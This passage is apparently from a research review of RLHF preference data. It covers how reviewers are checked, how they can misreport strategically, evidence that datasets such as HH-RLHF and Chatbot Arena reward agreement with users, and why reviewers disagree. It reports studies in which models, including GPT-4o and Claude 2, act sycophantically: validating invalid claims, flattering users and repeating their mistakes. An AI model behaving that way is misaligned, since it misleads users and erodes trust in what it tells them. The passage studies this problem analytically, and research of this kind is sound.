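Liu and colleagues conclude from their analysis that golden questions should have answers that careful people are nearly certain about, since otherwise a wrong answer may be an honest difference of opinion. The questions should also look like the ordinary tasks, or reviewers will save their attention for the checks. The researchers recommend using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, partly because reviewers can game a small set.

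To find suitable pairs, Liu and colleagues propose running an existing reward model over the unlabelled data and keeping the pairs on which it is most confident. On most of six public datasets, the reward model they used matched over 90% of the recorded labels in the tenth of pairs where it was most confident. This method is inexpensive, but if the reward model has already learned to favour agreement with the user, some of its confident choices will wrongly favour agreement, and reviewers who correct them will lose money. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts filter the pairs, which would help if the experts don't share the bias.

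They tested the second rule on 90 workers from Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies. Each worker saw nine pairs of answers and chose the safer answer in each. Two of the nine pairs were golden questions. For 45 workers, these looked like the other pairs. The other 45 saw them with an added line showing which answer to select to get the bonus. Workers in both groups earned a bonus of half their base payment if they got both golden questions right.

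With the realistic questions, workers who passed got 92.2% of the other seven pairs right, against 81.1% for those who failed. With the obvious checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap was therefore 11 points with realistic questions and 7 with obvious ones. The theory predicts a larger gap with realistic questions, but each pair counts for 14 points of a worker's score and the groups were small, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

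Workers could also fail the obvious checks by keeping to the actual task. In one pair, the user wanted to use social media to make an ex feel bad, and the added line was an instruction to select the answer that explained how. Anyone who chose the safer answer failed.

The experiment is about sorting reviewers. It gives little evidence about motivating them, because every worker could earn a bonus and there was no comparison group without one. The team also did not train a model on the labels. Liu and colleagues cite a 2011 crowdsourcing study by Christopher Harris in which rewards tied to golden questions made workers more accurate. But those workers did human-resources tasks, and we can't infer from their improved accuracy how much a language model would gain.

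### Asking the same question twice

The companion paper proposes a check that needs no answer key. The company shows a reviewer the same pair twice, some time apart, and sees whether the two labels match. Let δ be the chance that even an attentive reviewer is effectively guessing the second time. The labels then match with probability

1/2 + θ(1 − δ)/2

When δ is 0.02, a fully attentive reviewer matches 99% of the time and one who is attentive 70% of the time matches 84% of the time, even on pairs where reviewers disagree with each other. Comparing reviewers with an expert works badly on such pairs. If the reviewer population and the expert both lean 60/40 towards the same answer, a fully attentive reviewer agrees with the expert 52% of the time and one who is attentive 70% of the time agrees 51.4% of the time.

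Liu and colleagues estimate from preference data that, on three of four datasets, an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 of each reviewer's labels to judge the reviewer's attention reasonably well. That is a tenth to a half of the week's labels for a reviewer who produces 1,000, and the company might as well pay the experts to do the labelling. In their simulations, checking reviewers with repeated questions took fewer inspections, with the largest advantage where preferences were close to even. They did not try the method on actual reviewers.

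The check assumes that attentive people rarely change their minds. If their judgements are less stable and δ is really 0.3, a fully attentive reviewer matches only 85% of the time, and the company can't tell them from the 70% reviewer above. Like inter-rater agreement, the check also can't detect a consistent bias, so someone who always picks the answer that agrees with the user will pass.

### Guessing what the auditor wants

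A bonus for matching an expected answer gives reviewers another reason to guess what the auditor wants. Reviewers can't tell which tasks are golden questions, the ones checked against an answer key, so a reviewer who expects the key to favour obliging answers has a reason to choose them on every task. The principal-agent model can't capture this, because its reviewers choose only how attentive to be, not what to report.

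The rule about certainty answers the objection fairly well. If careful people nearly all agree on a golden question, a reviewer who answers honestly will usually match the key and has nothing to gain from guessing the auditor's opinions. This only works if the company follows the rule and reviewers believe that it does. A reviewer who thinks auditors also grade the contested pairs still has an incentive to guess their opinions.

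However, the rule leaves contested pairs unchecked, including many where a reviewer has to weigh correcting the user against doing as asked. A reviewer could answer every easy pair carefully, choose the obliging answer on every hard one, and still get a perfect score on the golden questions and pass the repeat check. The two rules are also in tension, because unusually clear pairs are not quite like the ordinary tasks. Once reviewers notice that only easy questions affect their pay, they have a reason to stop thinking about the difficult ones.

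### Reviewers who want to steer the model

The reviewers discussed so far care only about pay and effort. Others may also care about what the model does after training. If a reward model ranks answers by Borda count, these reviewers have a reason to misreport their preferences. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask whether any method is strategyproof, meaning that no reviewer can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report.

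One of their examples has two reviewers and two possible answers. Suppose the first reviewer cares only about warmth and the second only about accuracy. Answer A scores 1/2 on both, while answer B scores 3/4 on warmth and 0 on accuracy. If both reviewers are honest, A wins with a total benefit of 1, against 3/4 for B. If the first reviewer instead labels as if they disliked accuracy, A's apparent total drops to 1/2 and B wins. The first reviewer's benefit then rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the second's falls from 1/2 to 0.

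For one existing method, the team proves that a single strategic reviewer can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. Requiring a strategyproof method doesn't solve the problem, because with k reviewers, any such method can end up delivering only 1/k of the total benefit of the best model. With 40 reviewers, about as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, that is 2.5%. This limit comes from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting, under which a strategyproof rule either always follows one particular voter or only ever chooses between two fixed options. Both kinds of rule can turn out terribly for everyone else.

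These are worst cases, and Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method to avoid them. It estimates the weight each reviewer puts on each quality, then takes the median for each quality, with some caution for estimation error. Suppose three reviewers give accuracy weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. If the third reports 5 instead, the average rises from 0.57 to 1.93, but the median stays at 0.6. As each reviewer supplies more labels, the most anyone can gain by misreporting shrinks towards zero.

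The method assumes that the model can vary each quality independently of the others. This is hard to accept for agreement and accuracy, since a model can't both endorse the parent's claim about sound and correct it. The method also needs enough labels from every reviewer to estimate their weights separately. The paper is entirely theoretical, so it shows what a determined reviewer could do but doesn't test whether real reviewers would do it.

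### When people know they are training an AI

Some evidence on real behaviour comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If it is rejected, neither gets anything. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people respond to 24 proposals for splitting $10, and told about half of them that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. This group rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the other participants did, but treated fair offers the same way. In a second experiment, people did the same when only strangers would face the AI.

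Rejecting an offer cost participants little. They received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost them 15 cents, and only if that round was chosen. Still, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found the effect across five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People who had trained the AI also kept rejecting more unfair offers in a later session, after the researchers told them that their choices no longer trained anything.

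A follow-up study suggests that this behaviour came from an intuition about fairness rather than the strategic calculation described by the theory. In Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, participants trained an AI to respond to offers, including ones that some of them would make in a later session. A calculating participant would have accepted unfair offers, taking the money now and teaching the AI to accept low offers later. Participants mostly rejected them, even where this worked against their own interests.

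The effect also depends on people paying attention to what they are told. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI, but most of them skipped the explanation of how the training worked. Those who skipped it behaved like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected unfair offers more often. Reading was voluntary, so the readers may have been more principled to begin with.

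Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite the 2024 and 2025 experiments by Treiman and colleagues as evidence that reviewers sometimes override their own judgement to instil norms in a model. That goes somewhat beyond what the experiments tested. Participants split money and never compared chatbot answers. Paid reviewers also always know that they are training something, so they have no uninformed behaviour to depart from.

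If the effect carries over, it could work against pressure toward compliance. A reviewer who would enjoy a flattering answer might still reject it because they don't want to teach flattery to a model that talks to millions of people. Users who click thumbs-up without having read how the company uses their clicks wouldn't think about what they were teaching the model, which would be one more reason to expect clicks to favour agreement more than paid labels do. A simple test would be to ask some people which answer they like and others which answer a model should learn to give, then see whether the second group chooses the correction more often.

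## What preference datasets reward: agreement with the user

Several large datasets of reviewers' choices are public, so researchers don't need to recruit anyone to check whether reviewers favored answers that agree with the user. The labels don't record reasons, so researchers have to infer from the answers alone why a reviewer preferred one to the other.

### A regression on 15,000 choices

The best-known early attempt is by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the public Anthropic dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues also used. For each pair, GPT-4 answered a series of questions, such as which answer was more truthful, which was more polite and which agreed better with the user's beliefs. This gave 23 features, each scored +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if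 B did and 0 if they were level. A logistic regression then predicted the reviewer's choice:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

Each φ is a feature's score for the pair, and each α is the weight the regression gives that feature. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score gap split into 23 readable parts. The regression was Bayesian, with a starting assumption that every weight was close to zero, so a weight moved away from zero only as far as the data supported.

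It predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, close to the 72% predicted by a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors, though an authoritative tone was sometimes a better one. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. An increase from 50% to 56% corresponds to a score gap of 0.24. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. In the poster example, the obliging answer would gain from agreeing with the parent, and the correction would gain from being true. These gains would cancel out if the two features had equal weights.

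The regression can separate agreement from the other listed traits if enough pairs differ in one but not the other. If agreeable answers won only because they were also polite, the weight would go to politeness. Sharma and colleagues also left out one trait at a time to see how much a missing trait could distort the other weights. The general pattern held, but a trait that nobody listed could still distort the results.

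It can't show whether reviewers reward agreement with users who are wrong. The formula adds up the features, so it gives agreement the same weight in every conversation. Reviewers who liked agreement with true beliefs and mildly disliked agreement with false ones could still produce a positive weight. The feature is also very broad. If a user asks for a vegetarian dinner, a recipe without meat matches their preferences better than a beef stew, and a reviewer who picks it is not rewarding flattery. GPT-4 also judged truthfulness without an answer key. When it missed an error in the losing answer, the formula may have attributed some of the reviewer's preference for the correct answer to agreement, since users are often right too.

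### Sorting the claims first

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta designed the first study in their paper around this problem. They count agreement as sycophantic only when the model validates a claim, preference or self-assessment in a context that calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

An AI grader applies the definition in two steps. It first labels each claim the user makes as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. It then rates how agreeably the answer responds to that claim on a seven-step scale, from a strong challenge (0) through neutrality (3) to explicit validation (6). This rating doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. A separate yes-or-no flag, based on both steps, marks inappropriate agreement. Silent compliance counts as agreement, so the answer that includes the parent's two false sentences would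 be flagged even though it never says the parent is right.

To check the grader, three of the researchers labelled 299 answers, first separately and then again after discussing their disagreements. The grader matched their majority verdict 92% of the time (kappa 0.84). In all 24 mismatches, the grader flagged an answer that the majority did not. It also matched 92 of 99 verdicts that a group of experts had agreed on.

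The grader is probably less reliable on the preference data. When the team regraded many of the pairs with two other models, the kappas between graders were only 0.39 to 0.52 for inappropriate agreement and 0.29 to 0.41 for which answer was more agreeable. The main grader flagged 42% of answers, and one of the others flagged 31%. All three graders' labels still showed that reviewers tended to prefer the more agreeable answer in every dataset. Random grading mistakes usually shrink the measured preference, so the true one may be somewhat larger than the figures below.

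In Chatbot Arena, members of the public use an open website to compare answers, usually from two different models. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. For Community Alignment, which was built to study differences in values, reviewers in five countries chose among four answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of the three datasets and kept the roughly 42,000 in which the user made at least one claim.

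The main measure is a margin in percentage points, calculated as the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

| Claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
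| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and occurs mostly where agreement is appropriate. This fairly describes HH-RLHF, although the preference there is as strong for contested moral claims as for valid factual ones. It does not describe Chatbot Arena well, where the preference for agreeing with invalid moral claims is the largest in the table. Community Alignment seems to reward inappropriate agreement much less, but its American reviewers preferred the more agreeable answer by 10 points when the user's factual claim was false.

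The figures for these smaller slices are imprecise. The American figure comes from 375 comparisons, and the table includes any slice with more than 100. With 100 comparisons, half of them ties, chance could move a margin by about 14 points either way.

Reviewers also dislike being corrected when they are right. In Chatbot Arena, only the rejected answer wrongly challenged the user in 6.3% of pairs, compared with 2.2% where only the preferred answer did. The other two datasets show a difference in the same direction. This preference is sensible, but a model could learn from it that correcting people is risky.

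### Warmth in personal advice

Many requests contain no checkable claim. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) study personal advice and define social sycophancy as protecting the user's self-image too much. In one of their examples, a person found no bins in a park, hung their rubbish bags on a tree and asked whether this was wrong. GPT-4o called their intention to clean up commendable, while a human reply said they should have taken the rubbish home.

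They found 1,404 requests for advice in three preference datasets and had GPT-4o score the preferred and rejected answers. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language, such as hedged suggestions. They were no more likely than rejected answers to accept the user's framing of the problem, or to suggest coping with a situation instead of changing it. A later version of the work covers four datasets. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, it finds more social sycophancy in preferred answers, with differences that are significant but small.

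The two differences in the 2025 version concern tone more than content. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a different test of sycophancy, points out that the validation score counts any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even at the start of a correct, independent reply. For example, it would count "That sounds exhausting, but I think you owe your sister an apology." So the result may show only that people like kind answers.

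The lack of a difference in framing is weak evidence too. When Cheng and colleagues tested eight models on other advice questions, the models accepted the user's framing 90% of the time. If the answers in the preference datasets accepted it about as often, reviewers rarely had the chance to choose one that questioned the framing.

### Whether a small lean matters

Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences are probably part of the reason chatbots are sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from experiments with 2,405 people. Talking to a sycophantic model made participants more convinced they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, yet they trusted and preferred such models. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that the margins they report weaken the simple account that reviewers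 generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter.

The margins understate the preference for agreeable answers because they include ties. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of pairs, less agreeable in 19.8% and equally agreeable in the rest. When the two answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time in both Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, close to the 60/40 split assumed in the earlier examples.

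Inappropriate agreement is the kind that matters for sycophancy, and its margins are only 2.0 points in Chatbot Arena, 2.3 in HH-RLHF and 0.1 in Community Alignment. The table below applies the same correction. It uses only pairs in which the grader flagged exactly one answer, and converts the share won by the flagged answer into a score gap. It then applies the formula for idealised RLHF, in which β is the weight on the score, to a model that starts out agreeing inappropriately 30% of the time.

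| Dataset | Flagged answer wins | Score gap | Agreement at β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 0.32 | 37% | 53% | 91% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 0.21 | 35% | 45% | 78% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 0.02 | 30% | 31% | 33% |

So a 2-point margin could matter a great deal under strong optimisation, while a margin of 0.1 would hardly matter. These are illustrations rather than forecasts, because they assume that every flagged answer scores higher by the same amount and that the reward model learns the whole margin as a reward for agreement. Some flagged answers surely won because they were clearer or more complete. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not control for such qualities or train a model on the labels. Sharma and colleagues controlled for many of these qualities but did not separate true claims from false ones. No study has yet combined those controls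 with that separation on the same data.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a broader link between agreement and reward. Suppose 80% of users' claims are true. Reviewers choose the agreeing answer 65% of the time when the claim is true and 45% of the time when it is false, so they favour the correction on false claims. If a reward model can't distinguish true claims from false ones, it learns only that the agreeing answer is chosen 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 61% of the time. It will score agreement about 0.45 higher than correction on every claim, including the false ones. With these preferences, agreement scores higher whenever more than a quarter of the claims are true. A reward model that can identify false claims would avoid this, so the danger is greatest on obscure topics and on private matters that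 no model can check.

Results from actual training are mixed. Sharma and colleagues measured sycophancy in Claude 2 during reinforcement learning with a reward model trained partly on the data in their regression. As training continued, Claude 2 tailored its feedback more to what users said they liked and more often repeated their mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Adding a request for truthfulness to the reward model's input made the chosen answers even less sycophantic, so better answers had been available than the ones chosen without it. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier training also contributed.

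Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, investigated that last possibility using three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. On three sycophancy tests, the copies trained only to imitate written answers already scored at least 92% as high as the copies then trained on preferences. Preference training raised the score in 4 of 9 comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

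When a model already agrees with users most of the time, a rise of a few percentage points can be a large change in the odds of agreement. Preference training raised Tülu 3's agreement on opinion questions from 84.8% to 92.0%, which doubled the odds. But its sycophancy score fell by almost 6 points on a test of whether it abandons correct answers under pressure.

Yang and colleagues make a good case that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy in these models, but they show less about the role of human reviewers. Other models that had been through preference training wrote much of the material that the three models learned to imitate, so the three may have picked up reviewers' tastes indirectly. Some of SmolLM3's preference pairs also appear to match a large model's answer with a much smaller model's, without a person choosing between them. And in all three preference datasets,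 the chosen answers activated an internal signal associated with sycophancy slightly more strongly than the rejected ones did.

### Who chose, and in what role

The margin on invalid moral claims is +23.4 points among Chatbot Arena's voters, +3.4 among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, who played the user, and −2.3 among Community Alignment's reviewers. This fits the conjecture of Shapira and colleagues that people are worse judges of answers to their own requests. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Perhaps people want support when the problem is their own and become more careful when it is someone else's. Over all claims, however, HH-RLHF has a larger margin than Chatbot Arena, which the conjecture would not predict.

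Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions matter as well. A Chatbot Arena voter may simply pick the answer they like, while a reviewer on a project about values may think harder about what an answer endorses. This is plausible, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to test it:

- Chatbot Arena has more invalid claims than HH-RLHF, and more users who signal that they don't want criticism. Where its users made an invalid claim but seemed open to correction, the margin was −3.5.
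- Its voters usually compare two different models, so they may be choosing the better model, which also happens to be the more agreeable one.
- Community Alignment has far more conversations about how users see themselves, at 37% against 10% in Chatbot Arena and 13% in HH-RLHF.

Language does not seem to explain much, since the English part of Community Alignment has a margin of just +0.7. Comparing the same type of claim across datasets removes some of the other differences, but the requests and answers within each type still vary. Reviewers were not randomly assigned to different roles or instructions in any of the datasets, so the effect of either is unknown.

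It is also unclear how well these findings describe the labels used to train current commercial models, because AI companies keep most of those labels private. HH-RLHF dates from 2022, and none of the three datasets contains the thumbs-up clicks that OpenAI used in its GPT-4o update. A company could run a grader like this one on its own labels and publish the margins for true and false claims without releasing any conversations.

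## What datasets show about disagreement and unstable judgements

Most comparisons in those datasets record one person's choice, so they can't show whether a second reviewer would have agreed. Where several people have judged the same answer, they often conflict. Suppose ten reviewers see the poster example, in which a parent wants two false sentences about the speed of sound. Six choose the obliging answer and four choose the correction. At least four explanations fit that vote:

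- Two reviewers read the answers and prefer the obliging one, while the other eight click at random and happen to split evenly.
- The instructions ask for the more helpful answer. Six reviewers take "helpful" to mean doing as asked, and four take it to mean leaving the parent better informed.
- All ten understand the task in the same way, but six think a chatbot shouldn't correct people who haven't asked for it, and four think it should.
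- None of the ten has a settled opinion, and next week they might split 4 to 6.

Identical votes can have different causes, and the right remedy depends on the cause. A developer should screen out reviewers who click at random, but screening won't fix disagreement caused by vague instructions, and clearer instructions won't resolve a conflict of values.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often reviewers disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two public datasets built mainly from real users' requests. Four reviewers judged each pair of answers in MultiPref, and three to five judged each pair in HelpSteer2. Reviewers disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases where nobody felt strongly.

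The researchers then read samples of the disagreements and noted the likely causes, sometimes several for one pair. The most common was a difference in length, noted for 38% of the sample from MultiPref and 44% of the sample from HelpSteer2. Ambiguous requests accounted for about a fifth in each, and mistakes in an answer for 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement comes from personal taste, not from reviewers' errors. But this method probably understates carelessness. Nearly any two answers differ in length, so if a reviewer had picked the longer answer at random, the researchers could not have known and might well have listed length as the cause.

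### Carelessness

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 Americans to judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, where three to five reviewers per conversation would be normal. The people who chatted with the bot had tried to provoke it into unsafe replies. The team later removed 19 reviewers for careless work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. A second part of the dataset has 990 conversations with about 70 ratings each, from reviewers in India and the US.

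Agreement in DICES is low. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24 for all 123 reviewers, including the 19 who appeared careless. If those 19 had chosen labels at random, using each label as often as the other reviewers did, removing them would raise alpha to only about 0.34. Such obvious carelessness therefore explains some of the disagreement but not most of it.

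In HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, three reviewers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified a label of hate speech or offensive. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines posts where the reviewers disagreed only about whether the content was hateful or offensive, which made up 43% of all disagreements in the test set. When two reviewers chose different labels, the words they both highlighted made up, on average, 59% of the words that either had highlighted, compared with 57% when they chose the same label. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but still chose different labels.

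This suggests that most of these reviewers read the post and judged it by different standards. They may still have rushed, since someone skimming a short post would also highlight the slur.

The fairly well-understood remedy for carelessness is to check reviewers, remove the worst, and collect enough labels for random errors to cancel out. Speed is a crude test of carelessness, though, because an experienced reviewer may also be fast.

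### Unclear criteria

Two careful, consistent reviewers can interpret the same criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, comforting to another and practical to a third. Asking reviewers the same question again won't reveal this, because each will repeat their earlier answer. Detecting it requires interviews or a statistical comparison of how different people use the criterion.

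In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to infer each reviewer's criteria from their labels alone. A language model first checks each conversation for a long list of concepts, such as "model: asks a follow-up question". An algorithm then looks for a short set of rules that reproduces one reviewer's labels. A typical rule labels a conversation unsafe if two or three particular concepts appear together. The researchers then compare the reviewer's rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

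In one test, researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The inferred policies correctly reflected this difference. In wider tests on five AI labellers, the rules predicted 71–83% of labels.

The method found three patterns in DICES. Some reviewers marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user had written, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without rejecting a harmful claim, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had called such replies safe, but the instructions did not clearly cover them.

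Oesterling and colleagues treat the first pattern as a misunderstanding, which calls for better training, and the other two as gaps in the policy, which the developer should fill. This division is sensible, but the rules only describe which conversations a reviewer flags, not why. Someone who flags every conversation with a harmful user may have misread the task, or may think that staying friendly with such a user is itself unsafe. Oesterling's team also fitted each reviewer's rules to only 350 conversations, so some rules may fit by chance, and their data included the 19 reviewers whom DICES's creators had removed. I would want follow-up interviews before rewriting a policy on this basis, though developers could at least use the method to choose whom to interview.

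### Differences of value and expertise

Experts also disagree with one another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to score 360 chatbot answers to invented mental-health messages on eight factors, each with a 5-point scale. The measure of reliability was the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than from who scored them. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the factors, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm and least about answers on ADHD.

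In interviews, one of the psychiatrists put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and a third stressed cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging scores from psychiatrists with such different priorities produces a compromise that matches nobody's clinical judgement.

However, some of the disagreement may arise because some psychiatrists score more strictly than others. Their average scores differed by up to 1.69 points, and on one factor alpha was −0.20, which means they agreed less than they would by chance. If one psychiatrist scores two answers 2 and 3, and another scores the same answers 4 and 5, alpha is also −0.20, even though both prefer the second answer. A gap in strictness would disappear if they compared answers instead of scoring them. The interviews suggest that the psychiatrists differ in more than strictness, but people's explanations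 of their own judgements are often unreliable, and three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each approach is.

Reviewers may agree more when they are asked narrower questions. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional-support answers on three separate qualities. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 for soothing the user and 0.69 for reframing the problem, but only 0.40 for endorsement, the closest of the three to sycophancy. The endorsement figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

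Reviewers' backgrounds could also explain disagreement. DICES was designed to test this by recruiting reviewers balanced by age and ethnicity. When Aroyo and colleagues corrected for chance agreement, Latino reviewers agreed with each other more than other groups did, but white reviewers agreed the most on two measures without that correction.

Oesterling and colleagues also inferred a policy for each demographic group. In one conversation, a user claimed the Earth was flat, and the chatbot responded warmly, then changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older reviewers were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Reviewers with a college education judged this unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less judged it safe. Most groups had rules that flagged conversations the overall majority considered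 safe. These examples show that groups can differ on particular answers, but they don't show that demographics explain much of the disagreement overall.

Other evidence suggests that reviewers' demographics often explain little of their disagreement. Xu and colleagues found only a weak link between demographics and safety ratings in DICES, though the links were stronger in datasets about offensiveness, politeness and toxicity. A model they had built to use demographics did worse on DICES than one that relied more on the text.

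For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues collected about 23,000 choices from 550 people, mostly in the US and UK. Ten people chose between two possible actions in each of 2,262 dilemmas. Americans, English people and the remaining participants each chose the more empathetic action 42% of the time. Women did so 41% of the time and men 43%. The largest gap between age groups was between people under 35 (47%) and those aged 45 to 54 (41%).

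These averages could hide differences between the groups. If women chose empathy in half of the scenarios and men chose it in the other half, both groups would average 50% while disagreeing every time. The participants also chose actions for people to take and did not compare chatbot answers. Still, the results give little reason to think a developer could predict a reviewer's judgement from their age, gender or nationality.

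When the disagreement is about values, collecting more labels only measures it more precisely. Somebody has to decide whose judgement counts, or whether the model should behave differently for different users. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's policy. But the added rules can only mark answers as unsafe, so they always make the policy stricter. If five groups each flagged a different 4% of answers, the combined policy would reject 20%, including many that most people in every group thought were fine.

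### No settled opinion

The fourth explanation is the most awkward for RLHF, because it implies that some labels don't record a preference at all. Ghafouri and colleagues sort reviewers' responses into four types:

| Type of response | What the reviewer does | Typical sign | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having an opinion | Large swings when the same item returns | Exclude it or give it less weight |
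| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Different answers to equivalent wordings | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Misreads the task or the scale | High scores for obvious failures | Fix the task or screen reviewers |
| Genuine preference | Expresses a real view, though perhaps one still forming | Mostly stable answers | Train on it |

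They propose four checks for telling these apart. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the answers, or compare a reviewer's judgements of related items. The first check goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

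The team applied the first check to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100. They found 44 cases where a person's scores for the same answer from the same model differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The team classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the constructed preferences, a person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive.

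These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the team looked only at inconsistent scores. They also chose the categories partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have an opinion on the content, which helps explain why all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries were classed as non-attitudes. They matched the prompt, the answer and the model, but apparently not the earlier conversation, and a suggestion to change the subject may be welcome in one conversation but evasive in another.

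In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people scored how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. A single researcher judged that three pairs of these prompts asked for essentially the same thing in different words. A reviewer's scores for the two versions were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One reviewer gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a similar request about manipulating boron levels. The first version scored 15 points higher on average, so its wording seems to have pushed reviewers in the same direction, and adding more reviewers would not correct that.

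A reviewer who judges inconsistently may still have a preference. Suppose a reviewer weakly prefers the correction in the poster example and would choose it 75% of the time. If they saw the same pair twice, their choices would match only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Their labels would still contain useful information, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. Scores out of 100 may also be less stable than comparisons, since someone whose scores drift by 20 points could still prefer the same answer each time. A reviewer can also pass the repeat check by following a fixed habit, so consistent choices don't prove that a preference is genuine.

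The cheapest remedy is to repeat 5–8% of each reviewer's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. The team estimates that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. They also recommend giving reviewers an "unsure" button they can use without penalty, and leaving greetings out of preference data.

### The effect of removing inconsistent reviewers

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent reviewers from PluriHarms flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts and shifts the average rating by about 13 points out of 100. Both figures seem to overstate the effect. The 13 points is the gap in average rating between the more and less consistent halves of the reviewers. If the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

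The flips come from a simulation with panels of five reviewers. Compared with panels drawn from all reviewers, the majority label changed on 17 prompts when panels were drawn only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% appears to combine both counts. Removing only the less consistent half would flip about 11% of the labels. That is still a lot for safety labels, but the team did not compare it with removing a random half.

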